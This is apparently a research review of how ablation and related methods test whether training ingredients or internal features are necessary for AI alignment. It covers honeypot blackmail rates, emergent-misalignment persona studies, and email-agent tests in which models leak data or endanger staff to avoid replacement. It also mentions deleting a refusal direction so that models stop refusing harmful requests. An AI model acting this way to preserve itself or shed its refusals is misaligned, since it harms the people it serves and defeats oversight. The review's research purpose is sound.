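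A defender's better reply is to question the score. The 85 million tokens consisted of temptations that closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on them did not reduce misalignment in held-out audits, which are automated tests covering a wider range of situations than the training data. The model trained on difficult advice did better on those audits than the models trained on either size of honeypot dataset. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on synthetic honeypots and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

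The large dataset is a good counterexample to the claim that the rewrite is necessary only if success means a low honeypot score, because the figures of 2% and 19% are honeypot scores. Whether the rewrite is necessary for doing well on the audits is still open, and testing that would require scoring the same ablation on the audits too.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which further trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text and requires no new human labels. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably. They added this stage to a baseline recipe and kept the later fine-tuning on ordinary chats the same. With a large, well-made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

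This is strong evidence that the documents help, especially as the stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but it doesn't suggest that alignment needs them. The difficult-advice model was trained without them and still averaged about 1% across the three honeypots, so its blackmail rate can't have been much above 3%. We also don't know which part of the documents made the difference. Many of the stories portrayed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stayed calm in hard conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this matters, but they concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Swapping one sort of story for the other would settle the question.

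### When another ingredient does the same job

An ablation can also make a useful ingredient look useless. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* when they tested SDF in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. A charter tells the dispatcher to choose crews by fairness rules and never mentions price. Some models trained on documents about the charter, while control models trained on unrelated text. All the models then trained on worked examples of correct assignments.

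The charter had seven clauses, but the examples illustrated only five. On those five, the control models did as well as the models trained on the documents, because the examples alone were enough for them to learn those clauses. A researcher who tested only those five would wrongly conclude that the documents contributed nothing. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A smaller model managed 37% with them and 26% without, so compliance was still unimpressive in both.

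Two ingredients can hide each other completely. The rates below are invented.

| | With ingredient B | Without ingredient B |
|---|---|---|
| **With ingredient A** | 1% | 1% |
| **Without ingredient A** | 1% | 20% |

A researcher who removes only A or only B from the full recipe sees no change. A lab that dropped both ingredients because of these results would get a model that misbehaves a fifth of the time. Neither ingredient is necessary on its own, but the recipe needs at least one of them.

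To find this, researchers need a factorial design, which trains a model on every combination of ingredients. The interaction between A and B is the difference A makes when B is absent, minus the difference it makes when B is present. In the table, A lowers the rate by 19 points without B and by 0 points with it, so the interaction is 19 points. Leave-one-out ablations don't test the model with neither ingredient (the bottom-right cell), and Krishnamachari warns that changing one factor at a time cannot detect interactions.

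Testing every combination of ingredients is expensive, because k ingredients have 2 to the power k combinations. Six ingredients require 64 models, while training the full recipe and six leave-one-out versions requires only seven. Researchers can instead train a well-chosen subset of the combinations and still estimate some of the interactions. They can also focus on the pairs that seem most likely to do the same job, such as two datasets that both teach ethical reasoning.

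An ingredient's contribution can also depend on things that nobody thought of as ingredients. When the worked examples in Baines and colleagues' experiment fitted both the charter and plain cost-cutting, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, although it could still describe the charter and said it preferred following rules to making profits. In another model, the documents increased charter-following by 34% when training used worked examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

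This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the benefits of SDF last through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues mention that OpenAI researchers had found the opposite, that the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning. They also point out that their setting is simple, that they mostly trained one model per condition, and that AI companies probably have better methods than the public ones used in the study. The disagreement could easily come from differences between the training recipes. If so, how much SDF contributes to alignment depends on the rest of the recipe, and the question has no general answer.

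### Giving the shorter recipe a fair chance

Developers choose a recipe's settings, such as the amount of data and how fast the model learns from it, to suit all the ingredients together. Removing one ingredient may change the best settings for the rest. An ablation that holds everything else fixed therefore compares a well-tuned recipe with an untuned one.

The 19% in "Teaching Claude Why" may partly reflect this. Anthropic had already cut the rate from 3% to 1% on a different dataset by using about three times as much data, and more data might have helped with the unrewritten advice too. Better first drafts might also have helped. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses in these experiments, and Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could draft and rewrite in one step. If they're right, the rewrite was necessary only because the model writing the drafts wasn't good enough.

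Ideally, researchers would spend as much effort tuning the recipe without the ingredient as they spent on the full one. This matters mainly when the shorter recipe produces a misaligned model, because the ingredient may be necessary, or the researchers may not have tried very hard to do without it.

### Variation between training runs

Training is partly random. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, determines things like the order in which a model sees its training examples. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce somewhat different models. If an ablation compares only one run with the ingredient to one run without it, researchers can mistake a difference caused by the seeds for the effect of the ingredient.

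Training runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by more than the effects people are looking for. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks trying to improve the accuracy of models they had trained to reason in Greek, and built five new training datasets to do it. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

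They also worked out how many runs they would have needed. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs of each recipe is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, required about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points required about 40, but they didn't have the resources for either.

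Safety scores vary between runs too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with the same settings and five different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. But the main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held in every run.

The same applies to the two ablations of the difficult-advice data, though the comparison is loose because the scores measure different things. The 18-point gap is larger than either of these spreads, so the response rewrite probably makes a difference in its recipe. The 1-point gap is far smaller than either spread, so we can't tell whether the prompt rewrite makes any difference.

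### The probability of necessity

The causal theorist Judea Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) measures how often a success depended on one ingredient. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For the difficult-advice data, if the cause is the response rewrite and the outcome is good behaviour in a test scenario, PN is the share of passed scenarios that the model would have failed if Anthropic had trained it without the rewrite.

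Success rates don't usually determine PN, because they don't show which cases changed. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl give the example of a vaccine where 57% of older patients survive with it and 37% without it. The share of patients who would live with the vaccine and die without it could be as low as 20%, or as high as 57% if the vaccine also kills some patients who would otherwise have lived. No trial can determine which is true, because no patient can be both vaccinated and unvaccinated.

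The rates do set limits, however. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest possible ones for randomised data, meaning data in which chance alone decides which cases receive the cause. Let s₁ be the success rate with the ingredient and s₀ the success rate without it. Then

max(0, s₁ − s₀) / s₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(s₁, 1 − s₀) / s₁

Misalignment rates of 1% and 19% correspond to success rates of 99% and 81%. The lower bound is (0.99 − 0.81) / 0.99, or about 0.18. The upper bound is 0.19 / 0.99, or about 0.19.

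An example with 100 scenarios shows where these limits come from. The model trained with the rewrite passes 99 and fails 1, while the model trained without it passes 81 and fails 19. If the 1 scenario that the first model fails is also among the 19 that the second fails, 18 of the 99 successes depended on the rewrite. If it isn't, 19 of them did, but the rewrite also caused a failure in a scenario that the model would otherwise have passed. Tian and Pearl show that if an ingredient never causes such failures, PN equals the lower bound. The limits are much closer together than in the vaccine example because the model trained with the rewrite fails only 1% of the time, so the rewrite can't have caused many failures.

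About 18% or 19% of the rewritten recipe's successes depended on the rewrite, and the rest would have happened without it. PN describes individual successes and compares the recipe with one particular alternative, here the same pipeline without step 6, so this figure is not the probability that alignment needs rewriting. If the alternative is instead the 85-million-token dataset, which also had a success rate of about 99%, the lower bound becomes 0 and the upper bound becomes 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.01. For a developer who has that alternative, hardly any of the same successes depended on using the difficult-advice data.

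A strict necessity claim is much stronger than a high PN in one comparison. It means that success never occurs without the ingredient, so s₀ must be 0 and PN must be 1 for every alternative within the claim's scope. The calculation also treats 99% and 81% as exact, but measured rates have sampling error and vary between training runs.

AI researchers have one advantage over doctors here, because they can test both models on the same scenarios and count how often the second fails where the first succeeds. If the models' answers vary, they have to repeat each scenario several times, and the results still apply only to these two models, not to every model the two recipes might produce. But for these two models, researchers can replace the bounds with an estimate.

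### When removing an ingredient seems to make no difference

The misalignment rate was about 1% with the prompt rewrite and 2% without it, a difference within the error bars. The prompt rewrite may have no effect, or its effect may be too small for the experiment to detect, so this result doesn't show that the rewrite is dispensable.

Suppose researchers test two models on 300 scenarios each. The model trained with the full recipe fails 3, and the model trained without one ingredient fails 6. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +2.9 points, so removing the ingredient may have slightly reduced the failure rate or almost quadrupled it. A standard significance test finds no significant difference, and it would be even less likely to find one with only 30 scenarios. A lab that wants to declare an ingredient dispensable could therefore do so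 by testing too few scenarios.

A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the shorter recipe is not unacceptably worse. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest increase in misalignment they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the increase. If the whole interval lies below the margin, they can say that any increase is smaller than the margin. In the example with 300 scenarios, a margin of 1 point would give an inconclusive result, because the interval goes up to 2.9.

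Krishnamachari advises tying the margin to something substantive rather than a round number. For alignment, that might be how much misbehaviour a company's other safeguards can catch. The person who believes the ingredient is necessary should probably agree to the margin beforehand, since a wide enough margin would make any ingredient look dispensable. If a model trained with the full recipe misbehaves 1% of the time, a margin of 5 percentage points would allow a model trained without the ingredient to misbehave six times as often.

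Small differences between small rates take a lot of testing. To distinguish misalignment rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scenarios. For 1% and 2%, this is

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

By the same formula, about 40 scenarios per model are enough to distinguish 1% from 19%, so an experiment can easily show that the response rewrite matters without settling whether the prompt rewrite does.

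A non-inferiority test doesn't require much less data. If both recipes have a true rate of 1% and the margin is 1 point, each model needs roughly 1,550 scenarios for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number, to about 6,200. Giving both models the same scenarios and comparing them case by case can reduce these figures if the same scenarios tend to be difficult for both.

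The scenarios also have to be independent, which may be harder to achieve than writing enough of them. A language model can write 2,300 honeypots in an afternoon, but many will be the same story with different names. Suppose there are 230 plots with ten variants each, and results within a plot have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of scenarios by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 2,300 scenarios provide only as much information as about 820 independent ones.

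Testing each model on more scenarios doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If each recipe's misalignment rate had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across runs, researchers would need about 16 runs of each recipe to detect an average difference of 1 point with 80% power, even if they measured every model perfectly. Few labs will train 32 models to find out whether they can skip an inexpensive step.

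But they only need to do that to find out which recipe is better on average. The claim that no model can be aligned without the ingredient is refuted by one aligned model trained without it, even if that model turned out aligned by luck. The lab does have to test the model thoroughly on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

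## Removing a feature from inside a trained model

Researchers can also disable part of a trained model (ablation), which takes much less compute than training a second one. Ablation is also well suited to testing claims about a model's internals, such as the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests only because it represents them as harmful. If the model fails after the ablation, this shows at most that this particular model, as trained, depends on the disabled part, because the rest of the model can't adjust to the change.

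### Deleting what a probe finds

For every token a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In the models below, these lists mostly have between 128 and 5,120 numbers. A direction is a particular weighted mix of these numbers. Models often seem to store a fact about the text, such as whether it is in French, as a high or low value along one direction.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers record a model's activations on many texts, label each text, and fit the weights that best predict the labels. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers delete the direction. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

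h′ = h − (h · w)w

The product h · w measures how far h extends along w, so h′ has nothing left in that direction. The model then continues its computation from h′. Researchers usually conclude that the model needed the information if it gets much worse at its task, and that it didn't if its performance hardly changes.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far, or how many brackets are still open. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations, which should have failed if the information was gone. The new probe did as well as the old one in every case Jiang checked. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion for one model on the bracket task, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for another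 on the odd-even task. Yet after the deletion, the models themselves lost close to a third of their accuracy on the bracket task and at most 4.9% on the odd-even task. A researcher who assumed the information was gone would have been misled by either result.

Jiang explains this with a layer that has only two numbers. Let y be 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, and suppose the layer stores it twice, so h = (y, y). If the probe happens to use only the first number, then w = (1, 0) and h · w = y, which gives

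h′ = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y)

The old probe now reads 0 every time, but a new probe can read y from the second number. What happens to the model depends on which copy its later layers use. If they use the first, its accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If they use the second, nothing changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model can do without y. (A probe that weighted both numbers equally would have deleted both copies at once. The example therefore depends on the probe overlooking one, but the refitted probes show that real probes do overlook some.)

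### Deleting until no probe works

Jiang's repair is to fit a probe, delete its direction, and fit another to what is left, repeating until no linear probe beats chance. The deleted directions together form a subspace, which the researcher then removes from the running model. Removing so much could harm a model whatever the subspace contained, so Jiang also removed random subspaces of the same size for comparison.

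The measure of harm is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Chance accuracy on the odd-even task is 50%, so a model that fell from 98% to 64% would lose 34 of its 48 points above chance, a fraction of 0.71. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models on this task. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy on average, and Mamba-130M lost 0.89. Removing random subspaces reduced it by 0.024 and 0.013, respectively. Deleting single directions had suggested that neither model depended much on the information, but the better test reversed that conclusion.

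These figures are rough. Jiang stopped at 256 directions, when only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models had reached chance, and so treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied a lot between runs. On the bracket task, removing a random subspace caused a loss of 0.418 in Pythia because 256 directions made up a third of the layer, so the comparison there is much weaker.

After 23 deletions in one run with a small Mamba model, a new probe scored 51.4%, about chance, but the model still solved the odd-even task as well as before. This is the only case in Jiang's small-model experiments where the removal succeeded and the behaviour was unaffected, so it is the one good counterexample to the claim that the model needs linearly readable information at that layer. The information might still have survived in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. Nobody knows how to rule that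 out completely, because blocking one kind of nonlinear probe may not block another.

A necessity test therefore has to show that the component is gone before the behaviour can tell us anything about necessity.

| | Behaviour survives | Behaviour disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **A new probe still finds the information** | The model may be using another copy | The model is sensitive to the deleted directions, but may not need the information |
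| **No probe finds the information** | Evidence that the model doesn't need it | Evidence that this model needs it, if random deletions of the same size do little harm |

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an example of the top row. Disabling the activations that a probe relied on left a model's accuracy unchanged in all 32 combinations tested. The paper rightly concludes that recovering information from a model doesn't show that the model needs it. By Jiang's argument, though, unless a new probe also fails to recover the information, the result shows only that the models didn't need those particular activations. The same check applies outside the model, since removing human ratings from a dataset may leave human judgement elsewhere in the training process.

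### Choosing what to put in the gap

Researchers also disable whole parts of a model, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that these parts have no "off" value, so an ablation has to replace a part's output with something else. The replacement is usually zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other text.

Any of these can do harm beyond the loss of the feature. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, where the model lacks information it needs, from spoofing, where the replacement gives it false or incoherent information. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on empty will keep stopping at petrol stations, which doesn't show how well they would drive without a gauge.

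Li and Janson tried to reduce spoofing by searching for the constant value that did the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, substituting the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, and 33.0% as much as substituting the average. A study that used zeros could therefore make a typical component look about nine times as important as it is. This error favours claims of necessity. Overlooking a second copy can have the opposite effect, by hiding a real dependence.

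The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Through the Looking Glass*, it changed the measure of necessity by seven points, compared with thirty for sufficiency. The paper tested sufficiency by keeping only the chosen parts and replacing everything else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses from replacing parts with zeros and with averages. But both losses could include some spoofing, since Li and Janson found that zeros and averages each did more damage than the best constant.

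*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports less reassuring results. Replacing attention heads' outputs with their averages lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, whether the heads were linked to reasoning or came from the base model. The paper treats large effects from setting outputs to zero only as evidence of necessity "under complete removal".

### A part can be necessary for everything

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type, so most of the circuits passed an ordinary necessity test.

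They then removed the circuits belonging to other tasks. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and other large blocks, this did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Many of these parts seem to be necessary for the model to work in general, not for a particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points. An alignment researcher who disables a large block and finds that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests should check whether it can still do unrelated tasks, such as addition.

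A model can also have several circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections did the same computation. So finding a circuit that works is not evidence that it is necessary.

Researchers can be wrong about what a part contributes even when it is necessary. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in a Qwen model seemed to store which operation a question about clock times required. Disabling a set of five heads led by this one damaged the model's answers, its activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring them in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

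If the head stored "add", copying its activations from an addition question into a subtraction question should push the model towards adding. This raised the score of the addition answer by 1.209 on a logarithmic scale, but copying activations from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338, so the head probably carried something broader about the context. None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke doesn't rule out that some heads store an operation.

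### The misalignment persona

All these problems matter for research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, misbehaves on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model could already represent. This is a claim about what misalignment requires, but it also bears on alignment, because if broad misalignment never occurs without the persona, removing the persona is enough to prevent it.

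In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They located the persona by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. They then took a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, sampled 800 answers to eight open-ended questions under each condition, and had another language model judge them.

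Without any deletion, 21.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. Deleting the persona direction in the most effective band of layers reduced that share to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction left it near 22%. Deleting a persona direction found with insecure code didn't work either, so the effect was specific to this model's own direction.

Drake and Eberstadt call the persona "causally necessary", but they limit the claim because the misalignment didn't disappear. It is better to say that the persona contributes to misalignment. About 78 of the 800 answers (9.8%) were misaligned after the deletion, and if the persona was completely removed, each is a case of misalignment without it. A model fine-tuned on good medical advice gave about 1% misaligned answers, so the 9.8% is not just background noise.

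The probability of necessity roughly measures how much the deleted direction contributed to the misaligned answers. Its lower bound is (21.4 − 9.8) / 21.4, or 0.54, so at least 54% of those answers depended on the direction, whereas strict necessity would require 100%.

A defender of strict necessity can reply that the persona was still there. Jiang's results make this quite plausible, because the model could have held other copies of it. When Drake and Eberstadt deleted the direction in every layer, the rate of misaligned answers fell further, to 3.1%. But the answers also became less coherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so garbled text may explain some of the fall. Fitting a new probe after the deletion would help show whether a surviving persona caused the remaining misalignment.

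Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a persona subspace in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before any harmful fine-tuning, then deleted it from the activations throughout that fine-tuning. Deleting it reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace made no difference.

The model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so this result isn't clear evidence of strict necessity. The model may have needed the subspace to learn that behaviour at all, which would have left nothing to spread to other subjects. To show that the spread itself depends on the persona, an experiment would have to block the spread and leave the narrow behaviour intact.

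Nadaf also tried to remove the persona afterwards by editing the model's weights, but the tendency to misbehave survived three such edits. In one case, about 97% of the representation formed again inside the subspace the edit had cleared. Nadaf therefore proposes a "reconstitution certificate" to check whether an edit has removed a representation or only suppressed it. This check serves the same purpose for edited weights as refitting the probe does for activations.

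Interfering during training can even backfire. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model's activations away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Pushing in random directions didn't raise it. They think training compensated by relying on the persona more heavily. Nadaf's method deleted the subspace instead, which would have made such compensation harder. In any case, the effect of deleting a feature from a finished model is a poor predictor of the effect of training against it.

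There may also be more than one way to repair a misaligned model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that weakening a feature associated with megalomaniac declarations reduced misalignment in Google's Gemma 2 to about 1%. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the rate from 27.5% to 1.25% when the model had been trained on bad medical advice. Neither intervention is necessary for repairing that model, because the other works about as well. The features that caused the most misalignment when strengthened weren't always the ones that cured it when weakened, so a feature can be sufficient for misalignment without being necessary.

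### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does and how often. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has an effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires both interventions and tests of other explanations. They argue that papers often use causal language when they have only behavioural evidence.

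A claim that a model needs some internal feature belongs to the causal-mechanistic level. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues as an example of good practice. The study found a direction linked to refusal in several open models. When the researchers deleted this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but did about as well as before on tests of general ability. That rules out general damage to the models as the explanation, though it would still be useful to refit a probe after the deletion to check whether the feature could still be detected.

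Researchers also need to check that the feature represents what they think it does. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest material, such as obvious sarcasm and translations of deceptive lines, and the probes often labelled it deceptive. Deleting a direction found by such a probe might remove the model's representation of how villains talk without affecting its ability to deceive.

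Like Popper, they want anyone who proposes a mechanism to specify what would falsify it. A researcher could commit in advance to withdrawing the claim that the persona is necessary if new probes detect it no better than chance, the model keeps its general abilities, and it still gives misaligned answers clearly more often than a model trained on good advice. The researcher should also choose the judge in advance. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

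## Systems aligned without human feedback

To show that alignment doesn't require human feedback, someone has to train a system without it that behaves well. Disabling part of a finished model isn't enough, because that can't show what a different training method could have produced. Researchers have been trying to build such a system since at least 2022, but nearly every attempt used some human feedback, so whether they have succeeded depends heavily on what counts as human feedback.

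### Constitutional AI

The best-known attempt came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful outputs. Their method has seven steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, and the researchers use these judgements to train a "helpful-only" model with ordinary RLHF.
2. The helpful-only model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a model generated another 140,335.
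3. The model criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, chosen at random from a list of 16, and then rewrites the answer. It does this four times for each prompt.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests.
5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle.
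6. A reward model learns from these choices, mixed with human judgements about helpfulness.
7. The new model trains by reinforcement learning against that reward model.

In one example, the helpful-only model recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and rewrote its answer to advise against it.

People still did much of the work. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons by AI and 135,296 (about 43%) by people. People also wrote the principles and the examples that showed the models how to criticise and judge, and their ratings were used to train the helpful-only model, which produced every criticism and rewrite.

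Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbots less harmful than ones trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer harmless answers that explained an objection over harmless answers that were evasive. The human labels used to train the comparison models were collected earlier, when raters tended to reward evasive answers, so some of the advantage probably came from the change in instructions.

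Even taken at face value, the result refutes only the claim that training a harmless chatbot requires people to label harmful outputs. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness. They expected that a pretrained model and extensive prompting could replace those labels too, but left this for future work.

### SELF-ALIGN

Five months later, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried something close to that in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They started from LLaMA-65b, a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. They wrote 16 principles and 5 worked examples and used 195 seed prompts, fewer than 300 lines in all. By their count, InstructGPT had needed 77,000 human annotations.

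The base model generated a large set of new prompts from the seeds, including questions it was likely to get wrong, such as ones that need real-time information. It then answered them with the principles and worked examples in its prompt. Before each answer, it wrote "internal thoughts" about which principles applied. Sun and colleagues deleted the principles, examples and thoughts, then fine-tuned LLaMA on its own answers so that it would learn to answer this way without them. A final round of training made the answers longer. The team called the method SELF-ALIGN and the finished model Dromedary.

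In one test, models picked the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. LLaMA was right 77% of the time before this training and 83% after it, compared with 87% for ChatGPT. On the harmlessness questions, its accuracy rose from 71% to 91%, close to ChatGPT's 95%. When GPT-4 judged written answers, it rated the trained model, Dromedary, above Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, but below ChatGPT.

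Dromedary is a much cleaner case than Constitutional AI because its training used neither human ratings nor a model trained on them. The evidence that it behaved well is weaker, because recognising the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, and Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. They also noticed that Dromedary sometimes made up facts, contrary to its principles. Dromedary therefore refutes the claim that alignment needs human ratings if success means matching Text-Davinci-003, but not if it means matching ChatGPT.

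### AI raters against human raters

Neither experiment compared human and AI ratings with everything else held fixed. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came much closer in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. The reward models for these copies learned from the same datasets of paired answers, but in one case people had chosen the better answer in each pair, and in the other a larger PaLM 2 model had. The AI rater judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because an answer's position tends to affect a model's choice.

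People then compared the results with each other and with the baseline, the small model before reinforcement learning.

| Share of comparisons in which people preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback to the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback to the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between the two kinds of feedback were not statistically significant. On a third task, people judged 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI feedback to be harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human feedback and 64% from the baseline.

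That doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, but a counterexample only has to meet the agreed standard for success. If that standard was a clear improvement over the baseline, AI feedback met it on all three tasks.

It seems unlikely that the AI rater was passing on human ratings from its own training, because its developers had trained it to follow instructions but had not put it through reinforcement learning. The rater also didn't have to be stronger than the model in training. In one variation on helpful dialogue, the two began as the same model, and people still preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time.

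Human ratings still influenced the experiment in another way. Lee and colleagues tried several wordings of the rater's instructions and used the one whose choices agreed most often with people's, measured on three to four thousand rated examples per task. A developer with no human ratings couldn't have done that. A stricter experiment would fix the wording beforehand and consult people only for the final test.

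### Changing what the model reads

More recent work has focused on the text a model is trained on before anyone, human or AI, rates its answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, which describes how developers want a model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations that followed the specification. Neither stage used people's ratings of outputs.

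The idea is that examples alone don't determine what lesson a model draws. To show this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

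A more serious test used scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. With both stages of training, the misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

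The documents may not be necessary either. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations with written reasoning to as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents.

This is probably the best recent candidate for a counterexample, because acting well as an agent is harder than picking the better of two answers. But it counts only if the Qwen models had never been trained on human ratings before the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues used similar documents on Claude, but their results can't settle whether human feedback is necessary, because Anthropic also trains Claude with it.

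*Alignment Pretraining* avoids the problem by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, that showed AIs making good choices in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose between. On questions related to the documents, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On questions for which no documents had been generated, the figures were 6% and 40%.

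Those are large effects for a method that uses no ratings. But a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the untreated model may have had no strong tendency either way. These were also base models, which continue text and are not yet very useful as assistants. They could count as aligned in the sense of choosing the right action in a written question, but not in the sense of reliably doing what users ask.

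The same documents worked less well in a more capable model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on math, coding and reasoning problems, with rewards that a computer could check, and none received any safety training.

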